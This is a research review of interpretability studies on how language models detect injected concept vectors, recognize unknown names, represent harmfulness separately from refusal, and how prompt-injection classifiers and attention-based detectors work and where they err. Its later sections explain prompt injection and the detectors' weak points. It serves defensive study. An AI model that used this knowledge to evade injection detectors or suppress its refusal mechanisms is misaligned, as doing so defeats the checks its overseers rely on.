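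No small group of evidence carriers accounts for detection. Removing about 441,000 of them, roughly 7% of all the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61, gradually lowered the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying them all into ordinary runs raised the rate there to only about 10.5%. Removing so many may block much of the injection's effect on the MLPs, so a drop in detection is unsurprising.

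The same mechanism operates for concepts that Gemma misses. Removing evidence carriers also raised the gate's activation for monuments, a concept Gemma never detected. Missed concepts usually suppressed the gate less, so Gemma may miss them because too little evidence reaches the gates.

### Steering attribution

An ordinary attribution graph describes one run, but here the question is what the injection changed. A feature can respond strongly to the injection and have no effect on the answer, or affect the answer and not respond to the injection. *Steering attribution* gives credit only to features that do both. If $M$ is the target, $s$ the strength of the injection and $z_i$ the activation of feature $i$, the chain rule gives

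$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s} = \sum_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s} + \text{error term}$$

The first factor measures how much the feature changes the target, and the second measures how much the injection changes the feature. Suppose each unit of a gate's activation lowers the target by 0.01, and each unit of injection strength lowers the gate's activation by 200. The product is $(-0.01) \times (-200) = 2$, so the gate gets positive credit because suppressing it raises the target. A food feature that rises by 500 but has no effect on the target gets 0.

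The sum must cover a *complete cut*, a set of variables that all of the injection's influence passes through, with none downstream of another. One such cut is all the SAE features of the stream after one layer, plus the reconstruction errors, at every token.

These rates change as the injection gets stronger. As with integrated gradients, the researchers therefore add up the effects from zero to full strength, and they divide the result by the total change in the target:

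$$\mathrm{NI}_i = \frac{1}{\Delta M}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s'}\, ds'$$

This is the feature's *node importance*. An edge between two features has a similar formula, with an extra factor for how much the earlier feature changes the later one. With $K$ steps between zero and full strength, the node calculation takes about as much computation as $4K$ ordinary runs, however many features there are. Because the gradients pass through the softmax, the method includes changes in attention that a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

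For bread, the resulting graph runs from food features and more general features at layer 37, through evidence carriers, to the top gate in layer 45. This agrees with the ablations. The layer 45 MLP was the most important across concepts, and the layer 38 MLP also mattered for several. These importance scores can't be added, because influence that passes from layer 38 through layer 45 counts in both.

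Attention appeared more important in this analysis than in the ablations. For several concepts, the attention outputs in layers 39 and 61 had high importance, although removing any one attention layer had little effect on detection. Heads in several layers may perform the same function, so the remaining heads can compensate when one layer is removed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does not settle what role attention plays.

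### Where the signal begins

The injected vector is in the stream from layer 37, but it isn't yet a detection signal, because the stream could contain something similar whenever the text is about bread. A detection signal should respond when the bread vector is injected and not when the text merely mentions bread.

The evidence carriers in layer 38 are the first components to respond, but many of them cannot individually distinguish injected runs from ordinary ones. For example, a geology feature that activates when someone injects the concept of granite presumably also activates on a text about rocks. Together, the evidence carriers do distinguish the two kinds of run, and the gates in layer 45 combine their output into a response that is similar for many concepts.

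The researchers also steered Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts with the direction that separates well-detected from poorly detected concepts. With the direction calculated at layer 37, the answers sounded more assertive but not more surprised. With the direction calculated from the stream at layer 45 in injected runs, they also sounded noticeably more surprised. This hints that something like a signal for "this is unexpected" develops between those layers.

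The best-supported answer is that detection starts as many weak responses from layer 38 onwards and becomes a shared signal around layer 45. It's difficult to be more precise. For example, 1,000 evidence carriers might each contribute 0.002 to a total of 2, with the gate closing when the total is above 1.5. A researcher could then remove any 249 carriers without reopening the gate. So there is no earliest carrier that the model needs, and the point at which detection fails depends on the order in which carriers are removed.

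Layer 38 is also the first to respond partly because of where the researchers injected the vector. If they had injected it at layer 29, the first responses would presumably have come at layer 30, although the MLP in layer 45 would still have had the largest effect.

Even in the later stage, the model can reach the same answer by a different route. The researchers trained a single vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection of other injected concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. With this vector in place, the top gate was suppressed and the most important features were in layers 58 to 61.

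### Attention that changes and attention that matters

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues attribute a much larger role to attention. They asked the smaller Llama 3.1 8B which of several sentences contained an injection. With ten sentences, it was right up to 88% of the time when they injected at an early layer, but accuracy fell to chance for injections from about layer 11 onwards.

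To see how the model locates an injected sentence, the researchers injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2. For every head, they measured the change in attention from the last token to each sentence, and checked whether the injected sentence had the largest increase. It did for all 32 heads in layer 3, every time. Accuracy was between 67% and 97% in layers 4 to 8, and averaged 37% in the late layers, compared with 20% by chance.

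Adding a vector to what a head reads at a token changes its attention score there, whether or not the head has anything to do with detection. Layer 3 is the first to read the injected vector, so the other sentences are still unchanged and any change in attention there must originate at the injected sentence. It isn't obvious why attention increased in all 32 heads rather than decreasing in some, but this may only reflect how the heads respond to unusual vectors. The result shows that an observer could find the injection from the attention weights, but not that layer 3 detects it. To contribute to detection, a head must also copy something useful from the sentence, and later components must use it.

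Hahami and colleagues measured changes in attention without removing or patching any heads. They found that 59% of the model's 1,024 heads located the sentence better than chance, which seems too many for all of them to be important. They also applied the logit lens at the last token and found that the right answer ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The model therefore needed many more layers to turn the change into an answer.

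In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the causal role of attention heads in the same Llama model, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B. They injected a vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model for the token's label or "none". They then replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a run without an injection. For most heads, this barely changed accuracy, but one head in layer 17 of Llama stood out. They call heads like this *router heads*. When they forced the router heads to attend to a different labelled token, that token's label became the most common answer in all three models, though less consistently in Gemma.

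Zou and colleagues also searched for groups of heads that control whether the model reports any position at all. These 32 *gate heads* are in layers 13 to 16 in Llama, and are a different kind of component from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B. In one test, they combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. In Llama, the answer named the router heads' token in 37.8% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3.2%.

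So only a small part of the changed attention seems to affect the answer. But Llama was an unreliable detector in this task. Without an injection, it correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials, and in 13% when the labels were digits in a shuffled order.

The important role of heads here doesn't contradict the results for Gemma 3 27B. Zou and colleagues injected the vector at an earlier token, so heads had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, evidence carriers at the last token were already responding one layer after the injection, so heads had little information to carry. Zou and colleagues also chose groups of heads across several layers, whereas the Gemma study tested single heads and single layers, which can miss heads that can substitute for one another. Zou and colleagues left the MLPs for later work.

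### Layers in other models

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found no clear starting layer. They trained Gemma 2 9B to report injections, which raised its detection rate on new concepts from 0% to 90.8%. They then injected concepts at layer 28 and compared the resulting change in the stream with a shared "detection direction". The cosine similarity rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer. Removing small groups of heads had a negligible effect.

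Some of that rise follows from the definition, because the detection direction is the average change at layer 41, so similarity to it should be highest there. But a separate test supports the idea that the layers in between transform the injected vector into a form the model can report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted a linear map plus an offset that predicts the change at layer 41 from the injected vector. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal injection and 0.326 for adding the original vector at layer 41. This test measured a trained ability, though, and a model without that training may use another method.

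In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection in the second turn, so the model could detect it only through what its attention heads read from the earlier tokens. The logit lens showed "yes" beginning to appear around layer 48 of 64. The difference from an ordinary run was largest at layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

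Detection probably begins before layer 48, because the logit lens tends to pick up signals late. The drop at the end also shows that the final answer can be misleading. With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from only 0.2% to 0.3%. When a document explaining how a model might detect injections came before the question, an injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

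| Study | Model | Injection | Early sign | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Layer 37 | Evidence carriers, most common in layer 38 | Gates, layers 45–61 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 2 | Attention changes, layer 3 | Answer becomes readable, layers 4–20 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One token, at the layer that worked best | Gate heads, layers 13–16 | Router head, layer 17 |
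| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect | Layer 28 | Gradual rotation from layer 28 | Shared direction, layer 41 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21–42, earlier turn | "Yes" readable, about layer 48 | Peak, layers 58–62 |

The differences between these layers are hard to interpret because the studies injected at different depths and measured different things. But in most of them, the model needs several layers between the injection and a usable answer.

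### A general push towards "Yes"

An injection might simply make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they injected a vector at layer 0 with their highest strength, the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" rose by 3.19 on the question about an injected thought and by 3.22 on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was towards "No", but it was still the same for both kinds of question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a similar result for small models.

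*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues against this explanation for larger models, partly because features that promote "Yes" had no causal effect, and partly because opposite vectors can both trigger detection. These results count against the idea that some concept vectors happen to point towards "Yes". They are weaker evidence against a general push towards "Yes", because suppressing features that promote "No" also makes "Yes" more likely. If the gates respond in the same way when the model is asked an unrelated question, such as one about breathing underwater, they could be the source of the bias. Injecting the same vectors and measuring both the gates and the answers on unrelated questions would test this directly.

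Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran control questions of this kind in Qwen. Injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with a clear answer, compared with up to 39.1 points on the question about injections. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a large change in the logits can have little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% on the question about injections corresponds to about 4.4 logits. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.08%.

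Their ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because they started near 50%. A shift of 4.4 logits would have taken them to about 99%, but they moved by at most 8 points. A uniform push towards "Yes" therefore can't explain the result in Qwen. A less uniform push might explain part of it, because questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the question about injections did.

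Asking a model which of ten sentences contains the injection avoids the problem, since a preference for "Yes" doesn't help it choose. Llama's success on that task shows that it has some information about the injection, but not that Gemma's "Yes" depends on similar information.

### Unusual text or an unusual state

Another explanation is *probability matching*, which Lederman and Mahowald investigated in 2026. A model injected with the concept of bread may expect text about bread, which would make the actual prompt unexpected. The model could infer from this mismatch that something is wrong, without any access to the injection itself. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some but not all of the behaviour.

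The two accounts predict that the signal will start in different places. If the model is noticing surprising text, the signal should start at tokens it reads under the injection and should depend on how unlikely they seem. Injecting at only the last token of the prompt leaves no later text to surprise the model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected there, and their model detected most injections. Detection therefore doesn't require surprise at later text, at least in a model trained on the task. Repeating the test with the original Gemma 3 27B would be more informative.

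Even a signal that doesn't depend on surprising text might only indicate that the model's state is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into an answer.

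For tracing, the disagreement is mainly about what to call the signal. Running the same prompts through Gemma 3 27B and measuring how much they suppress its gates would help settle this. If they suppress the gates as much as injections do, the signal at layer 45 is better described as a sign that something is unusual than as a sign that someone has changed the model's activations.

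## Unknown names, harmful requests and prompt injections

In Gemma 3 27B, an injected concept suppresses gate features that are active by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names similarly. It declines to answer by default, and recognizing a name switches that default off. Harmful requests seem to do the reverse, switching on a refusal that is off by default. The evidence on prompt injections is still too mixed to tell which pattern they follow.

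### Unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. These labels depend on what the model has learned rather than on how famous the name is. At the last token of each name, they looked for SAE features that were active for one group and not the other:

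$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names in a group for which feature $j$ is active. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the highest, so a feature that responded only to basketball players wouldn't qualify. The best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

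The scores in Gemma 2 2B rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Features in earlier layers tended to work for fewer types of name. The best general features appear at layer 9, but the signal can be detected earlier. Galeone and colleagues' probe separated real from invented things perfectly at layer 5 of the same model.

Attribution graphs give a better idea of what writes the signal. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied with an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him. They traced the first word of the apology back to a group of "can't answer" features. These features are on by default because they receive direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and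 the assistant. Unknown-name features increase their activation. The unknown-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since their inputs are the tokens of the name and a generic feature for first names.

For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were off or weaker. A graph with these features as the target showed that features for known names and known answers inhibited them. Features specific to Michael Jordan activated those inhibiting features.

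The model first has to put the name together from its tokens. Ferrando and colleagues' activation patching suggests that early heads in Gemma merge the name into its last token. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) matches individual names to single MLP neurons, and the neurons it lists for organizations, such as the European Union and the White House, are all in layers 0 to 3. Recognition of particular names may therefore begin in the first few layers, with a general "known" signal building up later. The last token doesn't always hold the whole name, though. According to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), the middle-layer vector at that token is enough to recover a frequent name in full, but not a rarer one.

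Later attention heads use the signal. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 carry facts about the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature's direction at the name, these heads attended to it less, even when the name was famous. Adding the known-name direction increased their attention to it. The change was on the key side, at the name, so the heads were responding to a signal that was already there.

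The same directions affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, but the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside the normal range. More convincingly, refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction.

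Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much larger than the features' normal activations, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

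Several later results support the finding that models represent whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced their own results in Llama 3.1 8B. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of features in a method for making models forget, although it reuses the technique more than it independently tests the finding.

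It is less clear whether the signal tracks familiarity or the ability to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline. The familiar name had apparently switched off its default of declining, even though Haiku couldn't answer correctly.

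*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found the same gap in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The familiarity signal was already as strong as the test could measure in the smallest model, yet that model gave a fully correct answer for none of 42 well-known athletes, while the largest did so for 19. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, after the end of the question, that distinguished correct from wrong answers moderately well, scoring 0.73 where guessing gives 0.5.

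Two results for Gemma 2 2B also conflict. Adding Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name direction made the model refuse more, but adding Galeone and colleagues' direction for invented names made it refuse less. The directions came from different methods, and a direction that separates two groups well may still change the model's behavior in an unexpected way. It would be useful to patch both at normal strengths on the same prompts.

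### Harmful requests

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by looking at the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared each activation with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for accepted harmless ones:

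$$s^{\ell} = \cos(x^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(x^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless, accepted}})$$

They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that a chat template adds after it. At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, while at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused.

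This happened in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At the end of the request, grouping by harmfulness held across the layers of all three models. At the end of the template, the refusal pattern appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

A signal that is already present in the earliest layers might just reflect vocabulary, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. The refused harmless requests are a good control for this, because many of them contain alarming words in an innocent sense, as in "how to kill the lights in my room". Zhao and colleagues averaged $s$ over all layers at the end of the request and used its sign to classify the exceptions:

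| Model | Harmless but refused: classified as harmless | Harmful but accepted: classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The middle column suggests that the signal responds to more than alarming words. The last column is weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' view that models recognize harmful requests even when they accept them. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests they accepted fell on the harmless side, so the models may have failed to detect the harm in many cases.

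For the causal test, Zhao and colleagues calculated one direction at each token, as a difference of means. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make Llama 3 refuse it. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, with 94% refusals, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, with 100%. The best layer for an intervention isn't necessarily where the signal forms, so these results don't establish that detection happens at layer 9 and a decision follows at layer 11.

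A second experiment separates the harmfulness and refusal directions better. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A harmful request should therefore produce an agreeable word, and a harmless one a word typical of refusals. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests in Qwen2, the answer began to change from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The control question "Is it false that the color of a banana is red?" works the same way.

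The harmfulness direction may still be an average of several more specific ones. Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does. Lindsey and colleagues found a matching structure in Haiku, where features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, feed more general "harmful request" features, which feed refusal features. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, and the general ones mostly to conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. This suggests that the model learns about many separate harms from its original training texts and that later training connects them.

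Detecting some harmful requests also requires combining facts, as in the banana question. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. The onset of detection therefore can't be a feature for either substance alone.

Haiku's "harmful request" features were often active on the line breaks between the request and the assistant's turn. These tokens are part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal rather than harmfulness. Either the models differ or some of these features are better described as refusal features. Testing the features on requests that Haiku wrongly refuses or accepts would help decide between these explanations.

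*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) shows attention's role most clearly, in a related study of how Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, refuses politically sensitive questions. The detection signal formed at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one head attended to the sensitive word, but on control prompts with the same syntax it attended to punctuation. Later heads strengthened the push towards refusal. Detection depended on context, since the same keyword gave different scores at layer 16 when the framing changed.

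The layer-17 head is easy to miss because its direct contribution to the output was less than 1% of the total, ranking 292nd among 1,152 heads. Frank found it by patching each candidate head's activations between sensitive and control prompts in both directions. The head's effects were only 1.1% and 0.3% of the difference between the prompts, but far above what chance would produce. Removing the head also reduced the contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. He patched only ten candidates, so another head could matter more. The MLPs also made up about 23% of the direct attribution.

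Frank also included a control that many probing studies lack. The probes separated political from neutral prompts with 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. When tested on a political topic left out of training, the real probes kept 91–100% accuracy and the shuffled ones fell to chance.

Other work points to different layers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the parts of Llama 3.1 8B responsible for refusals. Most were MLP outputs in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, the last one, with few in between. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.3% of candidate connections were enough to rebuild most of a refusal signal at layer 15, but cautions that this doesn't show refusal is one-dimensional. Both studies explain refusal, so they can't be used to determine which layer first detects harm.

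### Prompt injections

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should only process, such as a web page it has to summarize. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate probes for whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. A model could carry a signal that an injection is present and still follow the injected instruction.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a dedicated detector instead of a chat model. It is a 12-layer transformer called DeBERTa, which reads a prompt and classifies it as an injection or benign. Their target is the difference between the two output logits. For head $h$ in layer $k$, with output $o^{k,h}$, they define an *influence score*:

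$$S_{k,h} = \big[(u_{\text{inj}} - u_{\text{ben}}) \cdot o^{k,h}\big]\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

The bracket is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of what all attention layers add. Both shares depend on how close a contribution is to the vector it helps to form. For example, if a head's direct contribution is 2, its share of its layer is 30% and the layer's share of the total is 20%, the head scores $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. A positive score is evidence for an injection and a negative score is evidence against it.

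Bouger and colleagues added up the scores layer by layer on about 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. For most of the network, evidence for and against an injection grew gradually and largely cancelled out. This changed in the last layers, especially when the classifier was wrong. Evidence for an injection rose abruptly near the end on false alarms, and evidence against one rose late on missed attacks.

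A few heads in the last two layers had most of the influence. Head 6 in layer 11, the final layer, averaged 0.13 on false alarms where the head favoured "injection", compared with 0.03 on attacks that the classifier caught. It favoured the opposite label on other prompts.

The model may detect an injection in earlier layers than the score suggests. The score compares every head's output with the direction that the final layer uses, so, like the logit lens, it can pick up a signal late. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest learning a separate projection for each layer, as in the tuned lens. Classifiers of this type also typically read their answer from a single token, and the late heads may only be copying to that token a signal that earlier layers computed at the injected instruction. The score also covers only attention heads, so it misses anything the MLPs write.

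False alarms and correct benign decisions are defined by the model's final answer, so their evidence must separate somewhere. The abrupt change near the end shows where the largest pushes along the output direction occur, but the mistake behind them could have happened much earlier. Training a probe at each layer to distinguish false alarms from other benign prompts would show how early the two groups differ.

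The ablations offer only modest support for the combined score. Removing the six heads with the most influence on correctly detected attacks lost 257 of roughly 10,000 detections, compared with 161 when the researchers chose heads by direct contribution alone and 117 when they chose by size alone. But when they removed the six heads with the most influence on correct benign decisions, the classifier lost 138 detected attacks and only 9 correct benign decisions. Choosing those heads by direct contribution alone did more damage overall. Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score finds the most important components, but only the first test supports this.

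It is also uncertain what the classifier detects. Some of the "injections" in the data are plain harmful questions that override no instruction, so the signal may partly represent harmful content. Prompt format also affects the scores. Those for prompts correctly classified as benign formed three clusters, one of long structured prompts, one of medium-length instructions and one of very short tasks such as translations.

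*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) includes Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injections from a chat model's attention. It looks for heads that attend less to the trusted instruction when the text contains an injection. Using 30 normal sentences and 30 artificial injections, it selected 19 such heads in a Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model. The Qwen model has full attention only in every fourth layer, from layer 3 to layer 39, so the method can't locate a change in the layers between them.

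Attention to the trusted instruction may fall even without an attack, because any new instruction competes with it for attention. *AlignSentinel* (2026) controls for this by distinguishing instructions that conflict with the trusted one from instructions that agree with it and from text with no instruction. Attention to the trusted instruction was weaker when another instruction conflicted with it, which suggests that the heads respond to more than the presence of a second instruction. To find where the signal first appears, a researcher would still need to know whether the drop in attention creates the signal or follows from a conflict that earlier layers have already detected.

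### Positive signals and suppressed defaults

For harmful requests, the model seems to compute a positive signal. Haiku's answers about bananas are similar, because concordance and discordance heads write a separate signal for each answer. Harmful content activates specific features, which activate more general ones. A researcher can find this chain by tracing back from the signal on a harmful prompt. The main risk is tracing too far back, to an early feature that responds only to an alarming word.

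Unknown names need a different search, since much of the signal consists of something that doesn't happen. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has these inputs (the numbers are invented, and the smaller effect of unknown-name features is left out):

| Source | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | 3 | 3 |
| Known-name features | 0 | −4 |
| Total input | 3 | −1 |

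A graph of the Batkin prompt alone attributes the "can't answer" feature's activation entirely to the conversation format, although the format is the same in both prompts. The known-name features don't appear in that graph because they are inactive on the Batkin prompt. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" feature is inactive, so an ordinary graph would leave it out. The researcher has to make that feature's input the target on the Jordan prompt and look for negative edges.

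The onset is then the layer where a *known* name first suppresses the "can't answer" features. An unknown name may have no corresponding event, so ablating components on the Batkin prompt would mostly identify those that maintain the default. A better test is to remove the known-name features' activity on the Jordan prompt, or copy that activity into the Batkin prompt, and see whether the "can't answer" features change.

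The two patterns can also occur together. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) shows that a safety feature can be inactive because other features suppress it. Even for harmful requests, a feature with zero activation may therefore be receiving evidence of harm that other features outweigh, so its input is worth checking.

The injection classifier adds up evidence for and against an injection, so it doesn't fit neatly into either pattern. If both totals grow from 1 to 5 over several layers, the net score stays at 0, and a researcher who tracks only that score would place the onset at whichever late layer first moves it away from 0. Bouger and colleagues avoid this by tracking the two sides separately. Attention Tracker's signal looks more like a suppressed default, since it measures a drop in the attention that the trusted instruction normally receives. Restoring that attention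 in a run with an injection, then probing later layers for the injection, would show whether the model's detection depends on the drop.
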